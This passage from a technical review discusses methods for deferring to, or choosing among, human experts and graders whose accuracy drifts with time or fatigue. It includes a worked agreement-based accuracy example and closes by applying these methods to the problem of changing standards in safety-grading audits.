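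|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |

The researchers had to exaggerate the drift to get these results. They took its timing from Vosshenrich and colleagues' comparison of trainees' reports with the final versions, and rescaled the drift to the range of accuracy seen in CheXpert's radiologists. At that scale the drift was too small to change any decision about when to defer, so they amplified it until the expert's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, and they describe the result as a stress test. For radiologists whose accuracy varies by realistic amounts, a rule that ignores time might do just as well.

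The rule that follows recent results can also go wrong when the expert departs from the pattern the rule learned. In the photograph task, the researchers continued the test for ten steps beyond the 50 used in training. When the simulated version of worker 54 was 10 points less accurate than expected during those steps, the rule did 1.6 points worse than the one that ignored time. Shorter lapses did less harm. During a 15-point drop lasting five steps, the rule's advantage for the same worker shrank from 0.90 points to 0.15, but it returned to normal afterward.

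Late feedback seemed to hurt more than inaccurate feedback. For worker 454, the 0.36-point gain from feedback fell to 0.27 when 30% of the feedback was wrong and to 0.15 when it arrived only every ten steps. These gains varied a lot between training runs, so the ranking is uncertain. It is plausible, though, because errors in feedback partly average out, while old feedback describes an expert who may have changed since.

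The method relies on simulated experts because training requires the expert's answer to every case, which the datasets don't contain. The researchers replayed real workers' answers to the photographs, but they haven't tested the system with working clinicians or content moderators.

### Selection that tires the grader

In that system, the expert's accuracy changes with time whether or not the system consults her. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models accuracy as depending on how many cases she has already handled. Each case tires her slightly, so it may be better to save her for harder cases later. In one of the paper's simulated curves, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the expert warms up, and then falls towards 70%.

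Their system learns a plan for a whole session, with upper and lower limits on how many cases the person receives. They report higher accuracy than existing methods on four sets of images. But the simulated person can't recover from fatigue during a session and is equally likely to misjudge easy and hard cases. If hard cases also cause more fatigue, the best plan could be quite different.

In an audit, this approach would reserve human grading for the most valuable outputs. An output's selection probability would also depend on everything the grader had already read, so the auditor would have to record that probability at each step and keep it above a minimum.

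### Choosing between graders

An auditor with several graders can choose which outputs to grade and who grades them. Many methods for combining people's labels still treat each person's accuracy as constant. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (2023), for example, explicitly assumes accuracy doesn't change over time. The methods in the table allow it to change.

| Method | How it estimates current accuracy | What it needs |
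|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* | Time step, with or without recent results | The right answer for every training case |
| Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues | Number of cases already handled | Correct labels and simulated fatigue curves for training |
| Duy and colleagues | Results from the options it has tried | Whether the chosen answer was right |
| *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* | Past accuracy, mood and fatigue | Earlier verified answers and reports of people's state |
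| Mazzetto and colleagues | Recent agreement between labellers | At least three labellers with independent errors |

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Duy, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers a pool of experts who are not always available. The system receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right, so it must sometimes try one that looks worse. With an exploration rate of 10% and five available options, each has at least a 2% chance of being chosen, so the system could detect that a tired expert had recovered.

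*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* runs simulations on five datasets, including handwritten digits and breast cancer cases, and assumes that fatigue lowers performance by 2% or 4%. Accounting for mood and fatigue reduced labelling errors more than it improved the resulting classifier. A real auditor would also need a way to measure mood, which graders may not want to report.

Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, estimate accuracy without any verified answers. For labellers i and j with accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ, the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is

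(2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of outputs, Ana and Cleo on 66%, and Ben and Cleo on 62%. Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If p is Ana's accuracy, then 2p − 1 = √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, so her accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 70% for Cleo. The method repeats this calculation over a recent window and adjusts the window's length as the agreement rates change.

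The formula assumes that graders are better than chance and that their errors are independent given the true label. Graders who share a rubric, a team leader and a queue could easily violate the second assumption. If all three graders agreed on every output, the formula would estimate each one's accuracy at 100%, even if they shared a mistaken standard.

### When the graders' standard is the only answer

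These methods can track a person's accuracy because they treat each item as having a fixed correct label. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) makes the same assumption in its general notation for about 60 labelling strategies, where a person's answer can depend on the time but every item has a true class. Duy and colleagues say that deferring to experts would be ill-posed without a consistent source of truth.

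Safety grading may have no fixed correct answer. Suppose a grader fails 30% of borderline outputs at first and 50% later because her threshold has dropped. If a panel checks her grades against her first standard, she is wrong on 20% of borderline outputs late in the audit, and the system records this as fatigue. If the panel uses her last standard, she is wrong on 20% of borderline outputs early in the audit, and she appears to have improved with practice.

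The choice of reference determines who grades what. In the self-harm example, a grader begins to fail replies that promise secrecy. If the system checks her against the original rubric, it counts each of these grades as an error and may send similar replies to the old judge, which marks them as clear. The auditor would then see fewer examples of the new harm. A system that treated the latest standard as correct would instead favour the graders who had moved furthest towards it, even if they had simply become careless about the rubric.

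Using graders' agreement in place of true labels only partly helps when standards change. *Learn2Agree* (2021) trains a classifier for tasks without an objective right answer by learning how much annotators agree on each item. Mazzetto and colleagues say their analysis extends to true labels that change over time, but their method infers accuracy from agreement alone, so it can't distinguish a change in the right answer from an error that every grader has started to make.

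An auditor can make the problem well defined by first choosing the target standard and then having a panel apply it to a random sample of outputs from each period. "Accuracy" then means agreement with that panel, and she can send outputs to the graders who currently agree with it most. The panel's standard can drift too, so she would need to check it by having the panel grade some outputs again.
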